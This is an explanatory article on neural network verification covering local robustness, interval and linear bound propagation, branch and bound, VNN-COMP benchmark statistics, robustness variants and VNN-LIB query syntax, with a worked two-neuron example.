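# Local robustness and richer properties in neural network verification

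## What a verifier is asked and how it finds an answer

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about what a trained neural network does on every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and even a small region around a single photograph contains more images than anyone could run. A verifier (some authors write "solver" or "prover") is a program that takes a network and a statement about it and attempts the proof. If it reaches an answer, it either proves that the statement holds throughout the region or produces an input on which the statement fails.

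Neural network verification focuses mainly on local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's classification. This property is also among the simplest to write down, and a network of two neurons is enough to show how a verifier checks it.

### Networks, properties and queries

For verification, a trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to every result. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with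 zero. A neuron is one such weighted sum together with its ReLU.

A property consists of a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the verification problem as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the network. Its example is ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, whose networks take five measurements of two aircraft (distance, angles and speeds) and return one of five steering advisories. One of the system designers' requirements was that the network never return "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For this requirement, P is a range for each of the five measurements, and Q is a comparison between output scores.

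Verifiers work on the negation of this. A query describes a counterexample, which is an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) formulates the query as whether some x in an input region X has f(x) in a region Y of undesired outputs. If such an input exists, the answer is *sat* (satisfiable) and the property is false. If none exists, the answer is *unsat* and the property is proved. This often confuses newcomers, because a user who wants a guarantee is hoping for *unsat*, which sounds like a failure. In practice, a verifier may also return *unknown* if its method finishes without settling the question, or end in a *timeout* if it reaches the time limit first.

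Verifiers receive networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for trained models. The query that accompanies the network is written in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes that there is only one network (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). Every year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on a shared collection of networks and queries. There, an instance is one network with one query and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances.

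How far to trust an answer depends on whether the verifier is sound, meaning that no counterexample exists when it returns unsat. A complete verifier returns sat or unsat on every query if it has enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, state that it is both sound and complete on ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The same report includes an entry for SobolBox, which samples points across the input region, refines the most extreme ones it finds, and returns unsat if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer calls those answers high-confidence but unsound, since a violation can lie between the samples.

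Soundness also depends on how the verifier models the network. Many verifiers treat it as a function on the real numbers, but computers run it in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the floating-point program.

### Local robustness, and a network small enough to check by hand

Let x₀ be an input, c the class that the network assigns to it, and ε a small positive number. Write f(x)[i] for the score of class i. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

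‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f(x)[c] − f(x)[i] > 0 for every class i other than c.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The distance ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the input region is a box in which all pixels can change at once, each by up to ε. The margin is the smallest of the differences f(x)[c] − f(x)[i]. It must be strictly positive, so a tie counts as a violation. Cordeiro and colleagues give a slightly different definition, which requires the output vector to stay within some distance δ of its original value and doesn't involve classes. From here on, local robustness means the version with classes.

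Now take a network with two inputs and two neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which chooses class 1 when h₁ exceeds h₂. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the two sums are 1.0 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the margin h₁ − h₂ is 0.8. Suppose the user wants robustness for ε = 0.1. The input region is the square with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, and the query asks for a point in that square where h₁ ≤ h₂.

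### Bounding without searching

Bound propagation answers such a query without checking individual points. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper bounds on each value that hold everywhere in the region. In the crudest version, interval arithmetic, each bound is a single number. Over the square, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and at most 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Neither range goes below zero, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Since this is positive, the query is unsat.

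The argument works because the limits describe a set that contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot. If every output in this set satisfies the property, the network's real outputs do too, as *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains.

The bound from interval arithmetic can be lower than the true minimum. The smallest margin on this square is 0.6, but interval arithmetic gives 0.4 because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at (0.5, 0.3), with the highest h₂, which occurs at (0.7, 0.3), even though no single input is at both points.

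For ε = 0.3 the pessimism becomes a problem. Now x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. The sum is at least 0.4, the difference is at most 0.8, and the bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. It would be a mistake to read this as a violation. All it establishes is that the margin never drops below −0.4, which is compatible with the network being robust and with its not being robust. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer unknown. (As it happens the network is robust at this radius, so the negative number is what the literature calls a false alarm.)

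In this example, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 4ε on the margin, while the true smallest margin is 0.8 − 2ε, both for ε up to 0.5. The interval proof fails from ε = 0.2 onwards, but the network is robust for every ε below 0.4. Elsaleh and colleagues would call 0.4 the network's local robustness radius at this input.

Part of the looseness comes from the ReLUs, which are usually classified by the bounds on their sums. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a ReLU neuron active if the lower bound on its sum is above zero, so that the ReLU always outputs the sum unchanged, and inactive if the upper bound is at or below zero, so that the output is always zero. Both kinds are called stable because they are linear over the region. A neuron whose sum can take either sign is unstable. At ε = 0.3, the first neuron is active, with a sum between 0.4 and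 1.6, and the second is unstable, with a sum between −0.4 and 0.8.

Linear bound propagation uses this distinction. For each neuron, it keeps two linear expressions in the inputs instead of two numbers. These are a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, and they are exact when the ReLU passes its sum through unchanged. This holds for both neurons at ε = 0.1, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The x₁ terms cancel, which they can't in interval arithmetic, and the bound is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the true value.

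No single linear expression matches an unstable neuron, because its ReLU has a kink at zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard substitute. If the sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier bounds ReLU(z) from above by the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and from below by a line αz, whose slope α it can choose between 0 and 1. The area between these lines and the ReLU is the relaxation error. For the second neuron at ε = 0.3, the upper line is ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4). The lower line is not needed here, because h₂ is subtracted in the margin and only its upper bound can lower the result. Subtracting the upper line from x₁ + x₂ leaves an expression whose smallest value is 0, at the corner (0.3, 0.1). This is much better than −0.4, but it does not rule out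 a tie, so the query stays undecided.

| ε | Interval bound on the margin | Linear bound | True smallest margin | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | unsat |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | unsat |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | sat |

The table also shows why verifiers struggle with large input regions. A wider region moves l and u further apart, which raises the upper line at the kink. Its height there is −lu/(u − l), which is 0 for the second neuron at ε = 0.1 and about 0.27 at ε = 0.3. A wider region also makes more neurons unstable. In a deep network the errors compound, because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the previous layer.

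The last row shows a real violation. The input (0.6, −0.1) lies within 0.5 of the original in both coordinates and gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.7, so the network assigns it to the other class. This answer comes from a concrete input, not a bound, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

### Splitting what the bounds leave open

At ε = 0.3 the only obstacle is the second neuron, whose sum may be positive or negative, so we treat the two cases separately. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU passes its sum through and the margin is again 2x₂, which is at least 0.2 over the region. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. The two cases cover the whole square and the margin is positive in both, so the query is unsat and the network is robust at ε = 0.3.

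The split helps only when combined with linear expressions. In the first case, plain intervals would still put h₁ at 0.4 or more and h₂ at 0.8 or less, giving the same −0.4 as before. The 0.4 in the second case is lower than it needs to be because it ignores the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ that defines the case. With that condition, the smallest margin is 0.6.

Branch and bound is an algorithm that repeats this step. In Ren and colleagues' version, the verifier keeps a queue of subproblems, which at first holds only the original query. It removes one and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and adds two subproblems to the queue, one in which the ReLU's sum is non-negative and one in which it is negative. When the queue is empty, the property is proved. The subproblems form a tree with the original query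 at the root.

Splitting restores completeness. Each split removes the relaxation error of one neuron, and once a subproblem fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear on the remaining inputs. Linear programming then finds the smallest margin in that subproblem exactly, up to rounding. If this margin is still negative, some actual input attains it, so the verifier can construct a counterexample, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes.

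Verification is hard because k unstable neurons may produce 2ᵏ cases, and for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, shows why. It takes random 3-SAT formulas, a standard example of a hard problem, and encodes each as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rules out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. An input is a counterexample to the property exactly when it solves the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on 3-SAT.

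Most runs check far fewer than 2ᵏ cases because the bounds usually close a branch early. Ren and colleagues measured how reliably splitting tightens the bound in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Across five image classifiers, the bound held steady or improved in 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the steps from a subproblem to one of its children. Timeouts are still common. Elsaleh and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to find the robustness radius of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits to within 0.001, which takes a series of queries at different radii for each image. Marabou finished 160 images within the time limit, and 185 when the researchers had it reuse conclusions from earlier queries.

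The choice of which neuron to split first therefore matters a great deal, and much research on verifiers aims to find better rules for making it. A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal strips is enough, because plain interval arithmetic then gives a margin of at least 0.05 on every strip, without linear expressions. Input splitting is attractive for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is impractical as a general method for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, because halving each range just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

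### What the leading verifiers have in common

Kaulen and colleagues observed in their report on the 2025 competition that the best tools "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs suit this method because propagating bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, and a verifier can process many subproblems in one batch. α,β-CROWN, the best-known example, also tunes the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent, so that the bounds are as tight as the relaxation allows before any splitting begins. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same kind of tool led that year's competition.

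Their report also allows a rough estimate of what splitting contributes, because one entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately omits it. SuperSimple first runs projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the slope of the network's output towards a misclassification. If that fails, it tries linear bound propagation, and it returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to prove the property. On the main track, SuperSimple produced 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison somewhat favours α,β-CROWN, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in 17 benchmarks to the winner's 24. But missing benchmarks would reduce a tool's counterexamples as well as its proofs, and SuperSimple's shortfall is almost entirely in proofs.

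## Why most queries ask about local robustness

About 60 percent of the 3,618 instances in VNN-COMP 2026 tested whether a network keeps its answer when one given input changes slightly, but only a third of the benchmarks did. Researchers have offered several explanations for the preference, most of which can be tested against the competition's data.

### Counting the competition's benchmarks

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. reprint the proposers' descriptions of 22 of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 and 23 of the 30 in 2026. The table groups the benchmarks by kind of property, with each benchmark in only one row. A relational property compares two or more runs of a network. A merged network combines several networks, or a network and other computations, in a single file so that a single-network verifier can read it. The synthetic tests exist mainly to exercise verifiers.

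| Kind of property | Benchmarks | 2025 | 2026 | Instances in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | CIFAR100, CORA, MetaRoom, safeNLP, TinyImageNet, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, ViT, YOLO; new in 2026: Challenging Certified Training | 9 | 10 | 2,155 |
| Other input-output conditions | ACAS Xu, Collins RUL | 2 | 2 | 248 |
| Relational, at least in part | NN4Sys | 1 | 1 | 194 |
| Merged networks | cersyve, cGAN, Dist Shift, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf | 6 | 6 | 314 |
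| Synthetic tests of verifiers | ReluSplitter, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench | 4 | 4 | 312 |
| Description missing | CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace, MalBeWare; new in 2026: adaptive cruise control, isomorphic ACAS Xu, monotonic ACAS Xu, smart turn | 3 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

Some of these placements are debatable. YOLO is an object detector, and its property holds if at least one bounding box still finds the same object with enough confidence. MetaRoom's pixel ranges come from tiny camera movements. In safeNLP, the input is a sentence represented by 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box around several rewordings of it. Without these three, the first row would have six benchmarks in 2025 and seven in 2026. On the other hand, Dist Shift checks whether a classifier still recognises a handwritten digit after shearing, which is a robustness property except in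 how it is constructed. Collins RUL, which predicts how long an aircraft component will last, combines robustness with monotonicity and fixed output ranges. The monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu sets have no descriptions, but their names suggest relational properties.

safeNLP also distorts the count of instances, since it supplies 1,080 of them, half of its row. Leaving it out lowers the share of local robustness from 60 to 42 percent. Local robustness is still the largest group by either measure, but it makes up a majority only of the queries. The distinction matters for the competition's ranking, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many instances the benchmark has.

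### Who can write the specification

A query needs a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, but for many networks nobody can write the input condition. A full specification of a cat detector, for example, would have to describe every picture of a cat in terms of pixel brightness. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, point out that writing such a condition by hand is no easier than programming the classifier directly. People train networks for such tasks because they cannot define the tasks themselves. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, say the field emphasizes local robustness because it still applies to image and text inputs, for which functional specifications are often impractical or impossible.

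A labelled image and a radius ε determine a local-robustness query, so a script can produce such queries for a whole dataset. The Traffic Signs benchmark, for example, has 45 queries, which come from three networks, three test images for each network and five radii. Writing them required no knowledge of traffic signs except the labels.

If this explanation is right, other kinds of property should appear where people can interpret the inputs. The clearest case is ACAS Xu, whose inputs are five measurements of two aircraft. Each of its 45 networks scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One requirement is that the system must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The query looks for a violation, which is an input in the ranges describing this situation where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any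 other advisory. A person who understands aircraft can write this requirement and debate the ranges, although someone must still convert them into the rescaled numbers that the network takes.

The benchmark has ten such properties, all from 2017. The organisers check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 instances. Even these ten hand-written properties leave most of the function unspecified, because they cover situations where the right answer is easy to state. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) plots the situations in which an ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn, and the region has an irregular outline that would be hard to describe by hand.

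Other benchmarks fit the same pattern. The networks in ml4acopf predict how to run an electricity grid, and their proposers check four types of constraint that engineers had before anyone trained a network, such as limits on the power flowing through a line. Input sizes follow a similar pattern. None of the nine benchmarks in the table's second, third and fourth rows has more than about 800 inputs, and five have six or fewer. In the first row, every benchmark except safeNLP has at least 784. A network with few inputs may still lack a meaningful specification, but it seems impossible to write one for a network that takes thousands of pixels.

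### Whether small regions explain it

Having thousands of inputs also makes a network harder to verify, so the same numbers would fit a second explanation: researchers ask about small regions because verifiers can handle them. As the two-neuron example showed, bounds loosen as a region grows, so one would expect verifiers to do well on small regions and badly on large ones.

The 2026 results don't follow that rule. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every ACAS Xu instance. Three tools also solved all 12 instances of the cersyve benchmark, whose queries cover the entire range of states that a control system can be in. On Challenging Certified Training, where no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range, the best tool solved 38 of 60. The comparison is skewed because Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, deliberately picked hard instances, including 18 that α,β-CROWN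 had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. But it shows that a small region can still be hard to verify if it has thousands of dimensions.

In preparatory runs that Ladner and colleagues also report, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. It timed out on 6.6 and 14.3 percent of the images for two networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For two networks of the same designs, trained for 8/255 and checked at that larger radius, it timed out on only 1.3 percent each. Surprisingly, the larger regions were easier to check, but the second pair had been trained to withstand larger changes and classified only about 57 percent of ordinary images correctly, against about 84 percent for the first. A larger region does loosen the bounds for a fixed network, but the number of inputs and the training method can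 matter more when comparing different networks.

Local robustness is the feasible question for image classifiers because it covers only small regions. Verifiers handle five-input networks well even over large regions, so region size doesn't explain why people ask so few questions about those networks.

### Adversarial examples as a motive

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) motivates verification largely by adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change too small for a person to see that makes the network fail. By then the best classifiers had passed 99.7 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but they still failed on such inputs. Test accuracy did not reveal these failures, so proofs were clearly needed.

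The form of the query also comes from the attack. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can choose any input in a box around the original image, and a local robustness query covers that same box. Projected gradient descent, which began as an attack, became a standard way for verifiers to look for counterexamples. Concern about attacks explains how the work on image classifiers began better than it explains the field as a whole. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark, comes from collision avoidance and has nothing to do with invisible changes to images. Robustness queries are also now used for harmless changes that can occur without an attacker, such as the rewordings in safeNLP.

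### How tools and formats reinforced the choice

Once most users were asking about local robustness, developers had reason to build for it. Alberti and colleagues write that the designers of VNN-LIB originally had local robustness in mind. They describe the language's specifications as consisting of a fixed range for each input, fixed ranges for the outputs, and comparisons between output scores, which suits local robustness well. Cordeiro and colleagues likewise write that the field put efficient algorithms and tools first and treated support for writing properties as secondary or unimportant.

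People who wanted to verify other properties had to adapt their networks to the format. The ml4acopf and LinearizeNN proposers both say they put part of their property inside the network file because of limits in VNN-LIB. The NN4Sys proposers made a bigger compromise. A learned database index can use several networks in a tree, where the first one chooses which network runs next. Verifiers could not handle this switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original design.

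VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, offers a partial test of this explanation because it allows several networks in one query. Four of that year's new benchmarks, with 50 instances each, exist only in the 2.0 format, which suggests that the old format had kept some benchmarks from being proposed. All four went into the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include in the main track. The results list six tools for the extended track and thirteen for the main track, so some tools evidently couldn't use the new format straight away.

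Of the four causes, the missing specification looks the hardest to remove. Better tools and formats can remove the obstacles to proving a relational property of an aircraft controller, but they won't supply the definition of a cat needed to specify correct image classification.

### Variants of robustness

Authors use "robustness" for several different conditions. Alberti and colleagues mention Lipschitz robustness and strong classification robustness as alternatives to the usual definition. The common forms of these variants place the following conditions on every input x within ε of x₀, where c is the class of x₀ and the user chooses δ, K and η.

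| Variant | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | f(x)[c] > f(x)[i] for every other class i |
| Bounded output change | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ K‖x − x₀‖ |
| Strong classification robustness | f(x)[c] ≥ η |

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how the Lipschitz condition differs from classification robustness. Each of its scores changes by at most twice the largest change in the inputs, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 2, measuring both distances by the largest coordinate. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the margin between the classes is 0.8. The Lipschitz condition allows one score to fall by 2ε while the other rises by 2ε, so it alone guarantees the class only up to ε = 0.2. The network actually keeps its class for every ε below 0.4. Conversely, a network can satisfy classification robustness even if its scores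 change a lot, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

Strong classification robustness does not always imply ordinary classification robustness. With ε = 0.45, the score of class 1 never falls below 0.1, so the strong condition holds for η = 0.1. But the input (0.6, −0.05), which is in the region, has scores of 0.55 and 0.65, so the network puts it in class 2. The strong condition does guarantee an unchanged class if the scores are probabilities that sum to one and η is above one half.

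A bounded output change suits a network that predicts a quantity rather than a class. The verifier checks whether the output stays in a box around the known output f(x₀). The Lipschitz condition is more awkward because its right-hand side depends on x, so inputs and outputs appear in the same inequality. If it must hold between any two inputs, not just around x₀, it becomes a relational property.

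Definitions of classification robustness also differ in two smaller ways: whether the class must be correct, and what shape the region takes. Fijalkow and Gupta require the correct class throughout the region, while Alberti and colleagues require only that the class stay the same. A network that classifies a 7 and every nearby image as a 1 satisfies the second definition but not the first. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define local robustness for any set of allowed perturbations, then use the box, with the option of holding some inputs fixed.

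### What verified neighbourhoods leave out

As stated in the table, all of these variants concern the surroundings of one known input. Geng and colleagues called this practice "data as specification" and measured how little it covers. On MNIST, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, they computed the distance between every two images of the same digit. For each digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. In one of their examples, a training image of a 1 has an adversarial example at distance 0.2 that the network classifies as an 8. A robust box around that training image therefore cannot reach as far as 0.2, and the closest test image is even farther away. They reported that such neighbourhoods cover 0 percent of test images.

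Their alternative describes a class by what happens inside the network. A neural activation pattern names some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find a pattern for the digit 1, the researchers passed the training images of that digit through the network and counted how often each neuron was active. The pattern requires neurons that were active for at least 99 percent of the images to be active, and those that were active for at most 1 percent to be inactive. The researchers then used Marabou to prove that no input, however far from known images, can follow this pattern and get another label. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit, or 84 percent.

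A higher threshold makes the pattern cover more images but makes the class harder to prove. When the researchers kept only neurons that behaved identically for all training images of a 1, the pattern covered 1,124 test images but was too loose to prove the class. Even after they restricted the query to a radius of 0.2 around one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. At the 99 percent threshold, the patterns for the other digits covered between 71 and 82 percent of their test images.

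Patterns can also enlarge the region that can be verified around a single image. The researchers took seven CIFAR-10 images for which the competition's queries had counterexamples. With a 90 percent threshold, six of the seven became provable at a radius of 0.012, and three remained provable at 0.12. These proofs rule out only one wrong class per image. No usable pattern existed at a 100 percent threshold.

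These numbers are old and come from networks of a few thousand neurons at most, and the same group has since refined the method. In 2024, Geng and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient pattern. Their basic algorithm removes the constraint on one neuron at a time and leaves it off if Marabou can still prove the class. On a slice of the ACAS Xu input space, they measured how much of the "weak left" region each kind of specification covers. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23 percent, while a pattern learned from the same points covered 10.61 percent. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 percent, and coarsening it raised the coverage to 32.43 percent. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

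A more basic limit is that the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to specify. Marabou proves that a certain internal state always leads to the output "1". Testing is still needed to check whether every input that produces this state is really a 1. An aviation authority or hospital also could not state a requirement in terms of neurons.

In 2019, Fijalkow and Gupta tried another way to test classifiers on unseen inputs. They gave a classifier images from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, and called the classifier globally robust if, for most random starting points, every nearby starting point also gave a correctly classified image. One of their classifiers scored 99.79 percent on the ordinary test set but 92.82 percent on images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of that drop may come from bad pictures, since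 people shown 100 images from one generator could identify only 96. Checking this kind of robustness to a precision of one percentage point takes about 10,000 local queries, and each query then took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so they searched for counterexamples instead.

Local robustness results offer some statistical evidence about unseen inputs. One of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 66 percent, which is the share of 10,000 test images for which the verifier proved that the network predicts the correct class throughout the neighbourhood. If future images resemble the test images, the network should be robust on roughly the same share of them. This estimate is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular new image.

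### Too narrow, or a foundation

Alberti and colleagues acknowledge work on fairness, on changes such as rotation, and on formal explanations, but conclude that the field remains centred on robustness. They see an urgent need for more expressive specification languages. So do Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of CAISAR and of Vehicle, another language for writing properties of networks. Both groups build the tools they say the field lacks, so their claim is worth checking against the benchmark counts. The counts support the claim for relational properties, which appear in only one described benchmark. They support it less for other properties, because more than half of the described benchmarks in both years fall outside the local-robustness row.

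The competition's organisers sound more optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues saw a significant increase in the diversity, complexity and scale of the benchmarks in 2025. A year later, Ladner and colleagues took the quick adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties, and hoped harder benchmarks would follow. The main track also widened in 2026 to include seven of the nine benchmarks from the 2025 extended track, among them the merged networks of ml4acopf and LSNC-ReLU. Still, the number of described benchmarks in each row barely changed between the two years, and the only addition was another local-robustness set. Whether properties are becoming more diverse depends largely on the new benchmarks that still lack descriptions.

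The field's critics and organisers overlap. Four of the eleven researchers who wrote Cordeiro and colleagues' paper also co-wrote the 2026 competition report. One of the four, Taylor Johnson, questions whether the whole effort is worthwhile in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* (2025). Johnson credits the field with better scalability, a wider range of tasks and case studies from autonomous systems to medicine, but considers the usefulness of that progress an open question and expects the answer to differ from one use to another.

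Verified explanations depend directly on local robustness. De Palma and colleagues compute these explanations by finding a set of input features such that, as long as they stay the same, changes of up to ε in the others cannot alter the network's prediction. The basic algorithm goes through the features in order. It lets the current feature vary together with all those already found harmless, and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature joins the harmless ones. Otherwise, the feature becomes part of the explanation and stays fixed from then on.

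De Palma and colleagues give the example of a small classifier with nine inputs, trained on breast-cancer data. The verifier finds features 1 to 5 and 8 harmless, produces a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on 7 and 9. The standard explanation therefore consists of 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 are included only because the verifier timed out. De Palma and colleagues instead label such features "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. The larger region then yields counterexamples for 8 and 9, which leaves 7 as the only unknown. With this change and a faster algorithm, they found counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. The basic procedure needs one local-robustness query per feature, or 784 for a 784-pixel MNIST image, so speeding up these queries makes the explanations faster to compute.

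## Testing whether a property fits a single-network query

Before looking for a verifier, someone with a new property should check whether VNN-LIB 1.0 can express it, because most verifiers read that format. Local robustness is easy to express, and the whole query for a network with two inputs takes a few lines.

### A complete query

For the two-neuron network at the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the query is:

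```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.3))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

X stands for inputs and Y for outputs, numbered from zero, so X_0 is x₁ and Y_0 is h₁. Operators come before their arguments, and the verifier looks for values that satisfy all the assertions. The query does not mention the network, so the verifier takes Y_0 and Y_1 to be the outputs of the network in the accompanying ONNX file for the inputs X_0 and X_1.

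The first four assertions state the input condition unchanged, but the last states the negated conclusion, h₁ ≤ h₂. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the query must do this negation by hand. If the last line were (> Y_0 Y_1), the verifier would search for an input that keeps its class. The original input does, so the verifier would return sat, and the user would conclude that a true property is false.

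Negation also swaps "and" with "or". With a third class, the property is that Y_0 exceeds both Y_1 and Y_2, and a counterexample needs only one of the two comparisons to fail:

```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

The ACAS Xu rule about "clear of conflict" requires some other advisory to score lower. The "or" is in the property, so the query needs only four plain assertions, one for each other advisory. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule whose query needs both "and" and "or". When an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, neither "strong left" nor "strong right" may have the lowest score. A counterexample is an input for which either "strong left" or "strong right" scores lower than all three milder advisories.

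### What the format covers

These queries all have the same form. The verifier looks for an input x such that

(x ∈ B₁ or … or x ∈ Bₚ) and (A₁f(x) ≤ b₁ or … or A_q f(x) ≤ b_q).

Each B is a box, which sets a fixed range for each input. Each matrix A and list of constants b define linear inequalities, some of which may be strict, and the outputs must satisfy all of them. The two-neuron query has one box and one inequality, Y_0 − Y_1 ≤ 0.

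The sources disagree about whether this is exactly what version 1.0 allows. Alberti and colleagues write that it restricts specifications to conjunctions of linear constraints, which would rule out "or". But Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, already report "simple disjunctions" in both conditions, and the 2026 rules allow disjunctions over conjunctions, so disjunctions are safe to use. The sources differ partly because Alberti and colleagues describe the property while the rules describe the query, and negation swaps "and" with "or". That can't be the whole explanation, since their formula, taken literally, excludes the "clear of conflict" rule from ACAS Xu, which was in the 2021 competition.

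The disagreement about whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allows linear arithmetic is harder to settle. Cordeiro and colleagues describe VNN-LIB as part of the linear real arithmetic of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Linear real arithmetic allows conditions such as 2Y_0 − X_1 ≤ 3. But Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 could not specify "properties involving linear arithmetic constraints". Roy and colleagues, who wrote version 2.0, say it has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

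The accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates what the VNN-LIB format was written to allow from what tools accepted. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) adopts SMT-LIB for properties and doesn't list which expressions are permitted, so the format as written allows a query to contain weighted sums and to mix inputs with outputs.

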